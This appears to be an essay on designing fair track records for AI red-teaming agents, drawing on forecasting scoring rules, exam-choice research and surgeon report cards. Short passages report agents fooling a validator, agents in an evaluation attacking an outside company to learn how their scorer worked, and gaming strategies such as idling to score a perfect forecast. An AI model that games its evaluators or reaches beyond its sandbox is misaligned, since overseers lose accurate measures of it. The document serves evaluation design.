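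Adding more questions does not always solve the problem, contrary to a common belief. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a counterexample in which one forecaster knows the exact probabilities and the others know nothing and say 50%. If there are at least 32 events, each with a 90% chance of turning out one way, the expert is more likely to win by saying 70% than by being even roughly honest. An honest expert beats her rivals only if more than 70% of the events go the likely way. Saying 70% lowers that threshold to 60%, but makes her forecasts less accurate.

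The expert gains very little from this. With 32 events and rivals who say exactly 50%, she would win more than 99.9% of the time by being honest. But an organiser who wants to use her forecasts would get 70% for events that are 90% likely. Monroe and colleagues also show that two forecasters stay roughly honest if both have a chance of winning and each is unsure enough of the other's forecasts and of the outcomes.

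### Prizes by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition with a fixed rule for picking one winner can make honesty strictly the best strategy in every case. They use a lottery instead. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better, each forecaster's chance of winning is

chance = 1/n + (own score − average score of the others) / n

The forecaster's chance of winning increases linearly with her own score, so maximising her expected score also maximises her chance of winning. Under a proper scoring rule, she does both by reporting the probabilities she believes.

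However, the lottery barely favours skill. Suppose the two forecasters in the earlier example say 80% and 90%, and the organisers score them by 1 minus the Brier score. If the event happens, their chances of winning are 48.5% and 51.5%. With 100 forecasters, nobody can have more than a 2% chance. Averaging scores over many events doesn't raise this limit.

A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win, but this can take many events. If one of two forecasters is better by 0.05 points per event, she has a 52.5% chance of winning each lottery and needs about 1,100 events for a 95% chance of winning overall. The version also depends on information about one event not helping forecasters predict another, which is doubtful for flaws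 in the same program. An evaluator of red-teaming agents who doesn't need to name a single winner can avoid the lottery by publishing every agent's score with its margin of error, or by paying developers according to their agents' scores.

### When the forecaster can change the outcome

Several of these rules work for red-teaming agents with little change. An evaluator can give every agent the same targets, count a skipped target as zero, compare agents on each target and announce in advance the penalty for false reports. Organisers already use peer scores for AI systems that make forecasts. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the top five bots in an autumn 2025 tournament beat their underlying models by 5 to 11 peer points per question. This comparison separates the value of the added software from the value of the model.

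Peer scores depend on who else takes part, so a company could enter several poor agents to make its main one look better. The evaluator should therefore choose the comparison group.

The biggest difference is that an attacker can affect the outcome it predicts, while a forecaster usually can't. Suppose an evaluator asks an agent how likely it is to break into a system and scores the answer with the Brier score. An agent that tries its best, has a 60% chance of success and reports that chance honestly has an expected score of 0.24. An agent that says 0% and then does nothing gets a perfect score of 0. The rule is still proper for any fixed chance of success, but it gives the agent a reason to change that chance.

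One solution is to reward success as well. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a reward that combines a point for a correct answer with a Brier score for the model's stated confidence, and report that this improved both accuracy and calibration. If the Brier score is subtracted from the point for success, an agent that honestly reports its chance p of succeeding has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². The agent with a 60% chance then has an expected reward of 0.36, while the idle one gets 0, so agents score best by trying and reporting their odds honestly.

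An evaluator can also ask the agent for the probability that a finding it has already submitted is valid, or that a given file contains a planted flaw. Both are facts about the target, so the agent can't make its forecast come true unless it tampers with the target or fools the verifier. XBOW's agent did fool one of its validators, and a proper scoring rule would have rewarded it for being confident that the trick would work.

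## Chosen exam questions and surgeons' report cards: adjusting for difficulty

An evaluator who cannot give every agent the same targets can try to correct the scores afterwards. Metaculus' peer scores do this by comparing forecasters only with others who answered the same question. A difficulty adjustment goes further by estimating how hard each target is and using the estimates to compare agents that attacked different targets. Examiners have tried this with candidates who choose their questions, and health officials have tried it with surgeons who can turn patients away.

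### The Rasch model

The simplest adjustment comes from educational testing. Georg Rasch's model, published in 1960, gives each agent a skill and each target a difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(skill − difficulty)))

An agent whose skill equals the target's difficulty succeeds half the time. Each extra point of skill multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7 on every target.

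Suppose a reference agent attempts every target on a list and succeeds on 50% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. If the evaluator sets the reference agent's skill at 0, the difficulty is 0 for the easy targets and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the hard ones. The evaluator then assigns easy targets to agent E and hard targets to agent H.

| Agent | Success on easy targets | Success on hard targets | Estimated skill |
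|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 0 |
| E | 88% | not assigned | 2 |
| H | not assigned | 28% | 2 |

E's success rate is 60 points higher than H's, but the two are equally skilled, because each has about 7.4 times the reference agent's odds of success on the targets it attacked. Without the reference agent, or some targets that both E and H attempted, nobody could tell whether H is weak or its targets are hard.

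*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) applies the model to language models. It explains that in the model, success depends only on the difference between skill and difficulty, so difficulties estimated from different groups of test-takers are comparable, apart from a constant shift. This holds only if a target that is harder for one agent is harder for all of them.

More elaborate statistical models also account for differences in how sharply targets separate strong agents from weak ones. *Position* (2025) points out that two AI models with the same accuracy can then get different skill estimates, so anyone publishing a track record should state which statistical model produced its figures.

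When every agent attempts the same list of targets, the Rasch model ranks the agents by their number of successes, so a success on a hard target counts no more than one on an easy target. Using the model would not have changed the fact that DARPA's final gave equal credit for easy and hard flaws. An organiser who wants rare finds to count for more has to add weights, for example by valuing each flaw at the share of the other agents that missed it. With seven agents, an agent would score 3.3 points in total for 20 flaws that five of the six others also found, and 5 points for five flaws that nobody else found. Like peer scores, these weights depend on who takes part.

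### Eleven agents with the same 250 tasks

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Rasch model to the results of eleven AI agents that had to find and repair planted flaws in open-source software. The task was defence rather than attack, but the statistics are the same. Every agent made four attempts at each of 250 tasks, and an attempt counted as a failure if the model's provider refused the request.

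Average success rates ranged from 42.0% to 67.1%, and the estimated skills put the agents in the same order, as they must when every agent attempts every task. The model also placed agents and tasks on a common scale. On a task of median difficulty, it predicted a 77% chance of success for the four leading agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five. The four leaders' skill estimates had overlapping margins of error.

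The results also suggest that a single skill score per agent is too simple. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, while Astra solved 17 that Opus never did. Luck may explain some of this, but the leading agent also changed between classes of weakness. Astra succeeded in 64.2% of all attempts and in 79.5% of those on cryptography and secrets, one of the easiest classes. If it had attempted only that class, its success rate would have been about 15 points higher. A Rasch adjustment would remove the part of this gain that comes from tasks that are easier for every agent. The rest, which comes from Astra's particular strength in cryptography, would still be counted as general skill.

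### Candidates who choose their questions

Examiners have offered a choice of questions since at least 1858, when an Oxford exam included many more questions than candidates had to answer. In an earlier version of the US Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which high-school students take for college credit, candidates answered three of five longer problems.

Suppose the candidates who choose essay 1 average 80 marks and those who choose essay 2 average 60. If the two groups are equally able, essay 2 is harder and its takers deserve 20 extra marks, but if the essays are equally hard, the second group is weaker and deserves none. The marks fit both explanations, so to decide between them an examiner needs to know how each group would have done on the essay it did not write.

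A compulsory section helps to compare the groups, but it does not make their essay scores fully comparable. Two candidates with the same compulsory score may have chosen different essays because each would have done badly on the other one. Wainer (1994), in *How Well Can We Compare Scores on Test Forms*, concludes that the usual corrections do not strictly apply because the missing answers are nonignorable, meaning that the reason an answer is missing is related to how good it would have been.

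Researchers can see how candidates would have done on the questions they skipped by letting them choose and then having them answer every question. Wang (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, did this with 213 chemistry students and concluded that an exam can offer a fair choice only when the choice is unnecessary. Scores are hard to compare unless all the questions are equally hard for everyone, in which case nobody needs a choice.

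*Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items* (Patterson, 2013) reviews similar experiments on essays. In one, candidates named their preferred topic and then wrote on that topic and another. Depending on the topic, 61 to 92% had preferred the one that earned them the higher mark, so some chose badly. In a high-school writing test in Georgia, candidates with a choice did no better than those without. Powers and Bennett (1998), in *Effects of Examinee Choice on a Test of Divergent Thinking*, tried choice in an experimental part of the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. According to Patterson, candidates who chose a question scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher on it than candidates who had to answer it.

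These gains are small, but the candidates had only a few questions to choose from. An agent that picks from hundreds of thousands of websites could gain far more. The gain also differs between people, so an examiner cannot remove it by subtracting the same amount from everyone who had a choice.

*Choosing* (Thissen and Wainer, 1992) reports that the questions a candidate chooses may measure proficiency as reliably as the graded answers. This complicates difficulty adjustment because candidates who answer a question can differ systematically from those who avoid it.

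Patterson simulated exam candidates choosing between two questions. When they chose at random, his statistical model estimated their proficiency and the questions' difficulty well. In another condition, candidates above a certain proficiency chose the easier question, while the rest could not tell which was easier. Only weaker candidates then answered the harder question, and the model's estimates of the questions' properties and the graders' strictness had serious errors.

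Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, call choice "anathema to standardized testing" unless the reasons for choosing are irrelevant to the skill being tested. They also conclude that choice doesn't reliably bring out candidates' best work. An exam can still offer choice if examiners measure each question's difficulty using answers from an unselected group of fully motivated candidates. Wainer and Thissen consider even this impossible for portfolios, where every candidate may submit a different collection of work. A bug hunter's record on HackerOne closely resembles such a portfolio.

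Letting students choose their questions can be justified when the topic is incidental. A history exam that tests how well students build an argument may be fairer if they can write about a period their teacher covered. Linn, Betebenner and Wheeler (1998), in *Problem choice by test takers*, accept that choice may be justified, but found that scores on Oregon's state assessment varied with the problem students chose. They want examiners to adjust for this before making high-stakes decisions. Patterson contrasts exams like the history one with medical licensing, where a candidate should not be able to choose between stitching a wound and drawing blood, because a doctor has to do both. A company buying a red-teaming agent is usually in a similar position to the licensing board, because the agent will have to test whatever the company's system contains.

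### How choice misleads the Rasch model

The Rasch model assumes that an agent's chance of success depends only on its skill and the target's difficulty, whether or not the agent chose the target. Suppose 100 websites all have difficulty 0, and half of them are built with a software framework that a specialist agent knows well. The specialist succeeds on 88% of the sites built with that framework and 12% of the others.

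If the evaluator assigns the agent all 100 sites, it succeeds on half and gets a skill of 0. If the agent chooses only the familiar half, it gets a skill of 2, the same as agents E and H. Adjusting for difficulty doesn't change this, because the reference agent finds both halves equally hard. If other agents also attack only the sites they know best, the difficulty estimates will be wrong too, because a site that only specialists attempt will look easy.

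### Surgeons' death rates in New York and Pennsylvania

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both kinds of rates in November of that year. Both states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were.

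Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, examined whether these report cards led hospitals to avoid sick patients. They used 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the US public insurance for the elderly, covering about 970,000 patients who had a bypass and about 1.8 million who had a heart attack. Most bypass operations are planned, so surgeons can decline a patient. A heart attack is an emergency, and the hospital where a patient first arrives almost always admits them, so it was much harder for hospitals to select these patients.

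The researchers compared trends in the two states with trends everywhere else, and separately with three neighbouring states. They measured how ill patients were by their hospital spending in the year before treatment. Between 1990 and 1994 it changed as follows, after inflation:

| Patients | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | +8.5% | +9.4% | +8.6% |
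| Bypass | −7.0% | +0.1% | −1.6% |

The health of heart-attack patients changed similarly in states with and without report cards, but the group of patients receiving bypass surgery became healthier in the states with them. After controlling for differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimated that illness among bypass patients fell by roughly 4 to 5%. In a survey they cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

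The share of heart-attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and healthier patients accounted for the whole increase. Sicker patients got fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the artery with a balloon. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by roughly 2 percentage points, against an overall rate of 9.4%, and they had more repeat heart attacks. Deaths among them rose in only one of the two versions of the analysis.

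Among patients who had a bypass, the share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies of New York had found similar improvements and attributed them to better care prompted by the report cards. Dranove and colleagues attribute the drop to the shift towards healthier patients, because outcomes for heart-attack patients as a whole did not improve. An agent's precision can likewise rise if it picks easier targets, without its customers' systems becoming any safer.

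The study has limits. Hospital spending is a crude measure of illness, and only two states had such report cards. The data cover at most the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues say that quality might improve later as weak surgeons leave and others invest in their skills. They also found that teaching hospitals treated a growing share of the sickest heart-attack patients. If these hospitals are better, the report cards helped send hard cases to the right place.

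Avoidance may also depend on the report card's design. California and Wisconsin reported deaths by illness rather than by operation, so a hospital could not improve its figures by refusing to operate on a patient already in its care. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence of avoidance there, although they had expected those report cards to have little effect on behaviour at the time. Publicity may matter too. A 2012 Healthcare Economist blog post on this research, *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores*, cites a 2012 study by Chen and Meinecke as further evidence that both selection and better care follow when report cards are public.

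### Why risk adjustment leaks

Risk adjustment is meant to let surgeons take hard cases without hurting their reputations. A statistical model uses recorded features, such as age and other diseases, to estimate each patient's chance of dying. The sum of these chances is the expected number of deaths, and one common method divides actual deaths by expected deaths. A patient with a 10% risk adds 0.1 to the expected deaths. If the estimate is right, the patient also adds 0.1 on average to the actual deaths of a surgeon of average skill, who therefore has no reason to refuse the case.

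But a surgeon examines the patient, while the model uses only the recorded features. Suppose the record says "diabetes" and the model gives every such patient a 4% risk. Half of them have a mild form and a 2% risk, the other half have a severe form and a 6% risk, and the surgeon can tell which patients have which form.

| Surgeon's choice of 100 patients with diabetes | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Ratio |
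|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases only | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Half mild, half severe | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Severe cases only | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |

The three surgeons are equally skilled. The model is also correct on average, so checking it against all patients with diabetes would not reveal the problem.

Dranove and colleagues give two further reasons for avoiding hard cases, which apply even if surgeons have no extra information about their patients. Outcomes vary more among the very ill, and a few unlucky deaths can ruin the reputation of a surgeon with a small practice. Weak surgeons also benefit from treating healthy patients, because almost any surgeon gets good results with such patients.

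Under the Rasch model, weak agents could go undetected in the same way. On targets of difficulty −3, agents with skills of 1 and 2 succeed 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, and even 100 attempts each would seldom be enough to tell them apart. At a difficulty of 1.5, their rates are 38% and 62%, and 100 attempts each would usually reveal the difference. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* accordingly searches for prompts that a model passes about half the time. An evaluator should at least publish each adjusted skill with its margin of error, which would be very wide for an agent that attacks only easy targets.

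### When an evaluator can rely on adjustment

If the evaluator assigns the targets, adjusting for difficulty lets the evaluator compare agents even when their lists differ, as with E and H. The lists need some overlap, and the difficulty scale has to fit all the agents reasonably well.

Adjustment can still work when agents choose their own targets, provided their choices depend only on features that the evaluator has recorded and included in the model. Suppose the specialist attacks 45 of the 50 sites built with its familiar framework and 5 of the other 50, picking at random within each half. Its raw success rate is about 80%. An evaluator who has recorded each site's framework can calculate the two rates separately, 88% and 12%, and average them to get the correct 50%. The second rate is very uncertain because it comes from only five attempts. With no attempts on the unfamiliar half, the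 evaluator would have no basis for estimating that rate.

XBOW's selection on HackerOne came closer to meeting this condition than its published record suggests, because its software scored sites on recorded features. If XBOW published those features for every site it considered and listed the sites it attacked, outsiders could correct for much of the selection, though not for choices its staff made on other grounds.

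Like a surgeon deciding whether to operate, an agent that inspects a target before deciding whether to attack may notice things missing from the evaluator's data, such as an outdated library or a careless comment in the code. Recording more features narrows the gap, but a capable agent will probably still notice things that nobody thought to record.

The evaluator can measure what remains by assigning the agent a random sample of the targets it skipped, a method borrowed from the exam experiments. If the specialist had attacked only the familiar half of the sites, the Rasch model would predict 88% success on the rest, or about 18 successes in a sample of 20, but the specialist would manage two or three.

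## A scoring design worked through with three agents

In this design, the evaluator assigns every target, so nobody has to estimate how an agent would have done on the ones it avoided. The design combines precautions that organisers have mostly used separately. For example, suppose three new invented agents, A, B and C, attack the same 100 programs. Eighty programs contain one planted flaw each, and 60 of these flaws are easy to find and 20 are hard. The other 20 programs are clean controls. Each agent may submit at most one report per program.

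### Sealed targets, drawn at random

The evaluator collects more programs than the test needs, say 400, and has a computer draw the 100 at random. The random draw prevents the agents from choosing their targets and the evaluator from favouring one developer's specialty.

The evaluator labels each flaw easy or hard before the draw. A flaw could count as easy if a basic fuzzer finds it within an hour. An evaluator who labelled the flaws after the test could adjust the labels to favour one agent.

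Developers must not see the targets beforehand, and agents must not have access to the answers during the test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked an outside company mainly to learn how their scorer worked, so sealed material must be kept on systems that the agents cannot reach. The agents also shouldn't know how many programs are flawed. If they knew that 80 out of 100 were, they would have a reason to report something on every program.

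### Clean controls

Software repositories are a ready source of clean controls. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) collects 500 known flaws, each with a copy of the code from just before the repair and one from just after. The repaired copy can serve as a control, but each agent should get only one copy from each pair, because comparing the two would reveal the flaw.

A control should also contain something the agent could mistake for a vulnerability. The agent in *Patch2Vuln* (2026) compares old and new versions of Linux packages to work out which flaw an update repaired. It correctly reported no vulnerability on all five controls, but in two of them the old and new program files were identical. The other three were better tests because they contained between 20 and 727 changed functions unrelated to a known flaw.

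Repaired code can still be unsafe. *Security Is Relative* (2026) describes several reports on repaired code that were scored as false alarms but may have been right. In one, about the emulator QEMU, a developer had acknowledged the missing check in a code comment. Some of the attack inputs in *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) also crashed the repaired version of the program. The evaluator should therefore investigate reports on clean controls as carefully as any others. If one proves valid, the program is no longer a clean control for any agent.

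### One budget for every agent

The developers freeze their agents before the test, as in *Agent Hacks Agents*, and each agent gets one run per program. One run can last a minute or a week, so *Agent Hacks Agents* also capped each attack at 500,000 input tokens, 50,000 output tokens and 600 seconds.

When two methods have the same budget, we can measure how much better one is than the other. With the same number of queries to the model GPT-OSS-20B, Wei and colleagues' automated system found 47 flaws, while human experts found 12. That ratio might be different with ten times as many queries.

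A failed search is also weak evidence of what a larger budget would achieve. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) points out that a model may have a small chance of solving a problem it has never solved. If an agent fails five times in a row on the same program, its chance of success on each try could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The record should therefore list a failed search as "not found within this budget".

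### A stated probability before each attack

Before attacking, the agent inspects the program and states the probability that it will produce a valid finding. If these forecasts are good, a customer can use them to decide which systems also need a human tester.

Agents' estimates of their own chances of success may not be good. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks. Before any attempt, each model read the task and the code and estimated the chance that an agent running on the same model would succeed. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, but the agent succeeded on 22% of the tasks. At that success rate, always estimating 99% gives a Brier score of 0.76, while always estimating 22% gives 0.17. These were repair tasks and the models are no longer the newest, so red-teaming agents may make better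 estimates.

An evaluator can correct general overconfidence by rescaling an agent's estimates, but rescaling does not make the agent better at predicting which attacks will succeed. Kaddour and colleagues measured this ability by pairing random successes with random failures. Depending on the model, the success had the higher estimate in 53 to 64% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even this measure can overstate an agent's foresight. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a pooled confidence score mixes real foresight with task difficulty. Suppose B finds 54 of the 60 easy flaws and 10 of the 20 hard ones, and forecasts a 90% chance of success on every easy target and 50% on every hard one. Over all 80 flawed programs, it scores 73% on the comparison of successes and failures, counting ties as half. Within either group it scores 50%, because it gives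 every program the same estimate. The evaluator should therefore report forecasts separately for easy and hard targets.

The forecasts belong in a column of their own, since an agent scored only on them could predict failure and then do nothing.

### Logging silence

The evaluator logs whether each run ends in a report, a verdict of "no flaw", a verdict of "could not tell" or a crash. The instructions should make clear that reporting nothing is acceptable. For example, *PROBE* (2026) used a prompt that told two models searching for bugs, "An empty array is a valid result", meaning that the list of findings may be empty.

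These are the invented results, with "no flaw" and "could not tell" combined as silence:

| Agent | Valid, easy | Valid, hard | Invalid, flawed programs | Invalid, clean programs | Silent, flawed programs | Silent, clean programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 54 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| C | 54 | 4 | 22 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

An owner can use the log to estimate how reassuring it is when an agent reports nothing. Suppose 5% of the programs at some company are flawed. If A examines one and reports nothing, the chance that the program is flawed falls only to about 3.2%, because A is silent on most flawed programs. If B reports nothing, the chance falls to about 0.7%. C always reports something, so it never provides this reassurance.

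### Replaying findings and naming the version

The evaluator runs each reported attack on a fresh copy of the program instead of relying on the agent's description. Conde and colleagues warn that an overly specific entry in a written answer key can cause evaluators to reject a valid finding because the agent reached the flaw by another route. Running the attack also avoids this problem.

Replay cannot settle every finding, so a person should read the ones it leaves unresolved. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a system that submitted 42 patches in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers likewise checked those patches by hand, and confirmed 31.

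The record belongs to one version of the agent in one set-up. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found that results changed with the build instructions, the form of the evidence given to the agent and the choice of verifier, even when the model stayed the same. Its reporting checklist includes the agent's tools and network access. The record should list these along with the model, the surrounding software, the settings and the date. If the developer replaces the model, the new version starts with an empty record.

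### Three agents, five scores

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 89% | 58% |
| Recall | 37.5% | 80% | 72.5% |
| Valid minus invalid | 30 | 56 | 16 |
| The same, with hard findings worth three | 30 | 76 | 24 |
| Valid findings × DARPA's accuracy multiplier | 30 | 64 | 56 |

A ranks first on precision, and B ranks first on every other score. C cannot beat B on these results, because it has fewer valid findings and more invalid ones. The order of A and C depends on how the score penalizes invalid reports. A is ahead if each invalid report cancels a valid one, but C is far ahead under the accuracy multiplier, which removes only 3% of C's points even though 42% of its reports are invalid.

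Counting hard findings three times widens B's lead over A from 26 points to 46. The weight of three is arbitrary. A buyer who already runs a fuzzer might give easy findings no weight, which would leave B with 10 valid findings, C with 4 and A with none.

The precision figures apply only to a test in which 80% of the programs are flawed. B raised a false alarm on 2 of the 20 clean programs. If only 5% of a customer's programs are flawed and B behaves the same way, its precision will be about 29%.

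### What a false report costs the reader

Suppose a valid finding earns 1 point and an invalid one loses L points. A scores 30 whatever L is, because it has no invalid findings. B scores 64 − 8L, which equals 30 when

L = (64 − 30) / 8 = 4.25

A overtakes B once the penalty for a false report, L, exceeds the credit for 4.25 valid ones. Under the penalty rule for forecasters who may skip questions, L = 4.25 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 81%, which is also the share of B's extra reports that are valid (34 of 42).

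Whoever sets L therefore decides which agent wins, so L has to reflect how much time the people reading the reports lose to a false one and gain from a valid one. If a company needs two hours to dismiss a false report and a valid one saves it 20 hours of later work, L is 0.1, and B wins with 63.2 points to C's 53.8 and A's 30. If a volunteer also needs two hours to dismiss a false report, but a valid report on a little-used program is worth only 20 minutes to them, L is 6, and A wins with 30 points to B's 16 and C's −194.

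Missed flaws have a cost too. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) notes that false alarms can overload analysts, while missed flaws can make it unsafe to rely on an autonomous detector. If each missed flaw loses M points, the total is

score = V − L × I − M × (80 − V) = (1 + M) × V − L × I − 80M

where V is the number of valid findings and I the number of invalid ones. The last term is the same for every agent, so penalising missed flaws has the same effect on the ranking as making valid findings worth more. With M = 1, a false report has to cost 8.5 points before A overtakes B.

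The evaluator should publish the counts so that readers can apply their own L. This recalculation is only approximate, because an agent told the penalty in advance would have behaved differently. If B had been told that a false report loses 6 points, it might have withheld its least certain findings and still beaten A.

### What 30 out of 30 proves

A's perfect precision is based on only 30 reports. An agent whose reports are valid 90% of the time has about a 4% chance of producing 30 valid reports in a row (0.9^30 ≈ 0.042). A common rule of thumb is that an event that has not happened in n trials could still have a true rate as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. A's true error rate could therefore be as high as 10%, and its true precision as low as 90%.

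The textbook margin of error hides this because it is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed share and n is the sample size, so it shrinks to zero when p is 100%. *Position*, a 2025 paper by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova on error bars for small tests, recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. The Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100% for A's precision and from 80% to 94% for B's. These ranges overlap, so even A's lead on precision is uncertain.

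The same limit applies to the clean controls. A raised no false alarm on 20 of them, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 15%. To show that the rate is below 1%, A would have to raise none on about 300 clean programs.

Publishing results for each program makes small tests more informative, because the same totals can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on which flaws each agent found. B found 10 hard flaws and C found 4. If C's 4 are among B's 10, the flaws that only one agent found split 6 to 0 in B's favor. If the agents were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur about 3% of the time. If the two agents found entirely different flaws, the split is 10 to 4, and equally good agents would produce one at least that lopsided about 18% of the time.

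A test with a hundred programs can also be less informative if the programs are related. If they come from ten projects, with ten programs each, and results within a project have a correlation of 0.2, the test is about as informative as one with 36 unrelated programs. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that even the usual correction for such groups gives unreliable margins of error on small tests, and they prefer Bayesian methods for those.

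### A separate record for self-chosen targets

Testing agents on assigned programs does not measure how well they find promising targets, which is a useful skill, and it leaves out live systems. An evaluator can keep a second record for targets that the developer chooses, provided that a reference agent attacks the same targets with the same budget and the same penalty for invalid reports. This record counts only the difference between the two agents' scores.

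The developer registers each target before attacking it. The evaluator then copies the target and runs the reference agent on the copy. If the target is a live website, both agents have to attack it at about the same time, before the owner repairs anything, and the owner has to agree to the second attack.

Suppose A's developer picks 40 neglected web applications and B's picks 40 well-maintained ones, and neither agent submits invalid reports:

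| Agent | Flaws found by the agent | Flaws found by the reference agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 | +2 |
| B | 24 of 40 | 8 of 40 | +16 |

A succeeds on 95% of its targets and B on 60%, but A's customers would have learned almost as much from the reference agent. A's lead of two over the reference agent could also easily be luck.

*Agent Hacks Agents* contains a real example of raw rates and differences disagreeing. The table compares its system, AHA, with the benchmarks' own published attacks, using success rates averaged over the three models in Claude Code:

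| Benchmark | AHA | Replayed attacks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 77.4% | 65.2% | +12.2 |
| DTap | 47.6% | 48.6% | −1.0 |
| AgentDyn | 25.0% | 10.7% | +14.3 |

AHA has its largest lead on the benchmark where it succeeds least often. Its success rate on DTap is almost twice as high, but there it adds nothing on average to the published attacks.

The difference is a poor basis for ranking agents that chose different targets. When the reference agent finds 36 flaws in 40 programs, no agent can beat it by more than 4. This limit encourages developers to choose harder targets, but it also makes an excellent agent look ordinary on easy targets. The evaluator should therefore not add this record to the one for assigned targets.

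### How developers could game the design

A developer who knows the reference agent can test it privately and register only targets where it fails. For example, if the reference agent cannot log in to websites, any agent that can will score very well on sites with a login page. Using several reference agents without announcing which one will run makes this harder. A specialist will still gain by choosing targets in its specialty, as it does under the difficulty models used for exams.

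A developer might also register a target after a human colleague has found a flaw in it. The evaluator can require a full record of the agent's run and look for unexplained leaps, but a developer could give the agent a hard-to-notice hint. This is one reason to trust the record for assigned targets more.

A developer can game that record too, by entering ten equally good versions of B and publishing only the best result. Chance alone would raise the number of valid findings from 64 to about 69. The evaluator should publish every entry, including those the developer would like to withdraw.

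Track records for politicians, pundits and chief executives raise similar problems. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes software that would rate such public figures on whether their factual claims, predictions and promises held up. To avoid rewarding people who say only boring things or delete statements that have aged badly, it suggests "counter-metrics" that track who makes interesting claims and who deletes them. Boring claims correspond to easy targets and deleted claims to unreported failures, so recall on hard flaws and the log of silent runs are both counter-metrics.

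Forethought also suggests occasionally changing the evaluation method for AI systems, so that developers cannot tune a system to one formula. For red-teaming agents, varying the targets and keeping the announced penalty fixed is safer, because an agent needs to know the penalty to decide what to report. Forethought's proposals support parts of the design but don't include a scoring rule. They also don't solve target selection, since nobody can assign a politician a random list of topics.

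### Leaks and ageing targets

Targets can leak into a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an audit of the language model Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test for agents. Grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests turned up in 23.3% of the model's attempts and in none of its predecessor's. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying how high or low each voice may go. When researchers asked the related Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks.

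A model provider can also obtain sealed targets during the test, because an agent that runs on a hosted model sends the code it examines to that model's provider. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that testing a model over the internet risks exposing the test material. If the developer hands over the model, the evaluator can run it on its own computers. The evaluator can also get the provider to agree not to keep the data. Otherwise, the evaluator should treat the target as exposed after one use.

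Scores also leak information about the targets. A developer who hasn't seen any target can enter two versions of an agent that differ only in whether they report on Java programs, then compare the scores to learn whether those reports help. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a competition for AI systems that solve visual puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk that developers had tuned their systems to those tasks. Limiting each developer to two entries a year and rounding the scores would slow the leak.

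Secrecy conflicts with publishing results for each program. One compromise is to replace a quarter of the programs every round and publish full results only for those removed. The new targets can reuse known flaws. *PatchBench* (2026) moves old flaws into the newest version of the same project that can take them, then changes the surrounding code so that a memorised repair no longer works. Such changes are needed because most known flaws are old enough to appear in training data. Only 21 of the 500 flaws in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* became public in 2026.

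Changing familiar tasks can expose memorisation. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, small changes to 89 programming tasks lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. But the changed tasks may also have been harder.

A frozen reference agent helps separate the two explanations, as long as its training ended before either set of targets could leak. Suppose B finds 80% of the flaws in the old programs and 50% of those in the new ones, while the reference agent finds 50% of both. The new programs are then probably no harder, and B may have seen the old ones. With 20 new flawed programs, the reference agent's rate has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the evaluator would need a larger batch to be confident. The reference agent should run on a model that the evaluator can store, because a provider may withdraw a hosted one.

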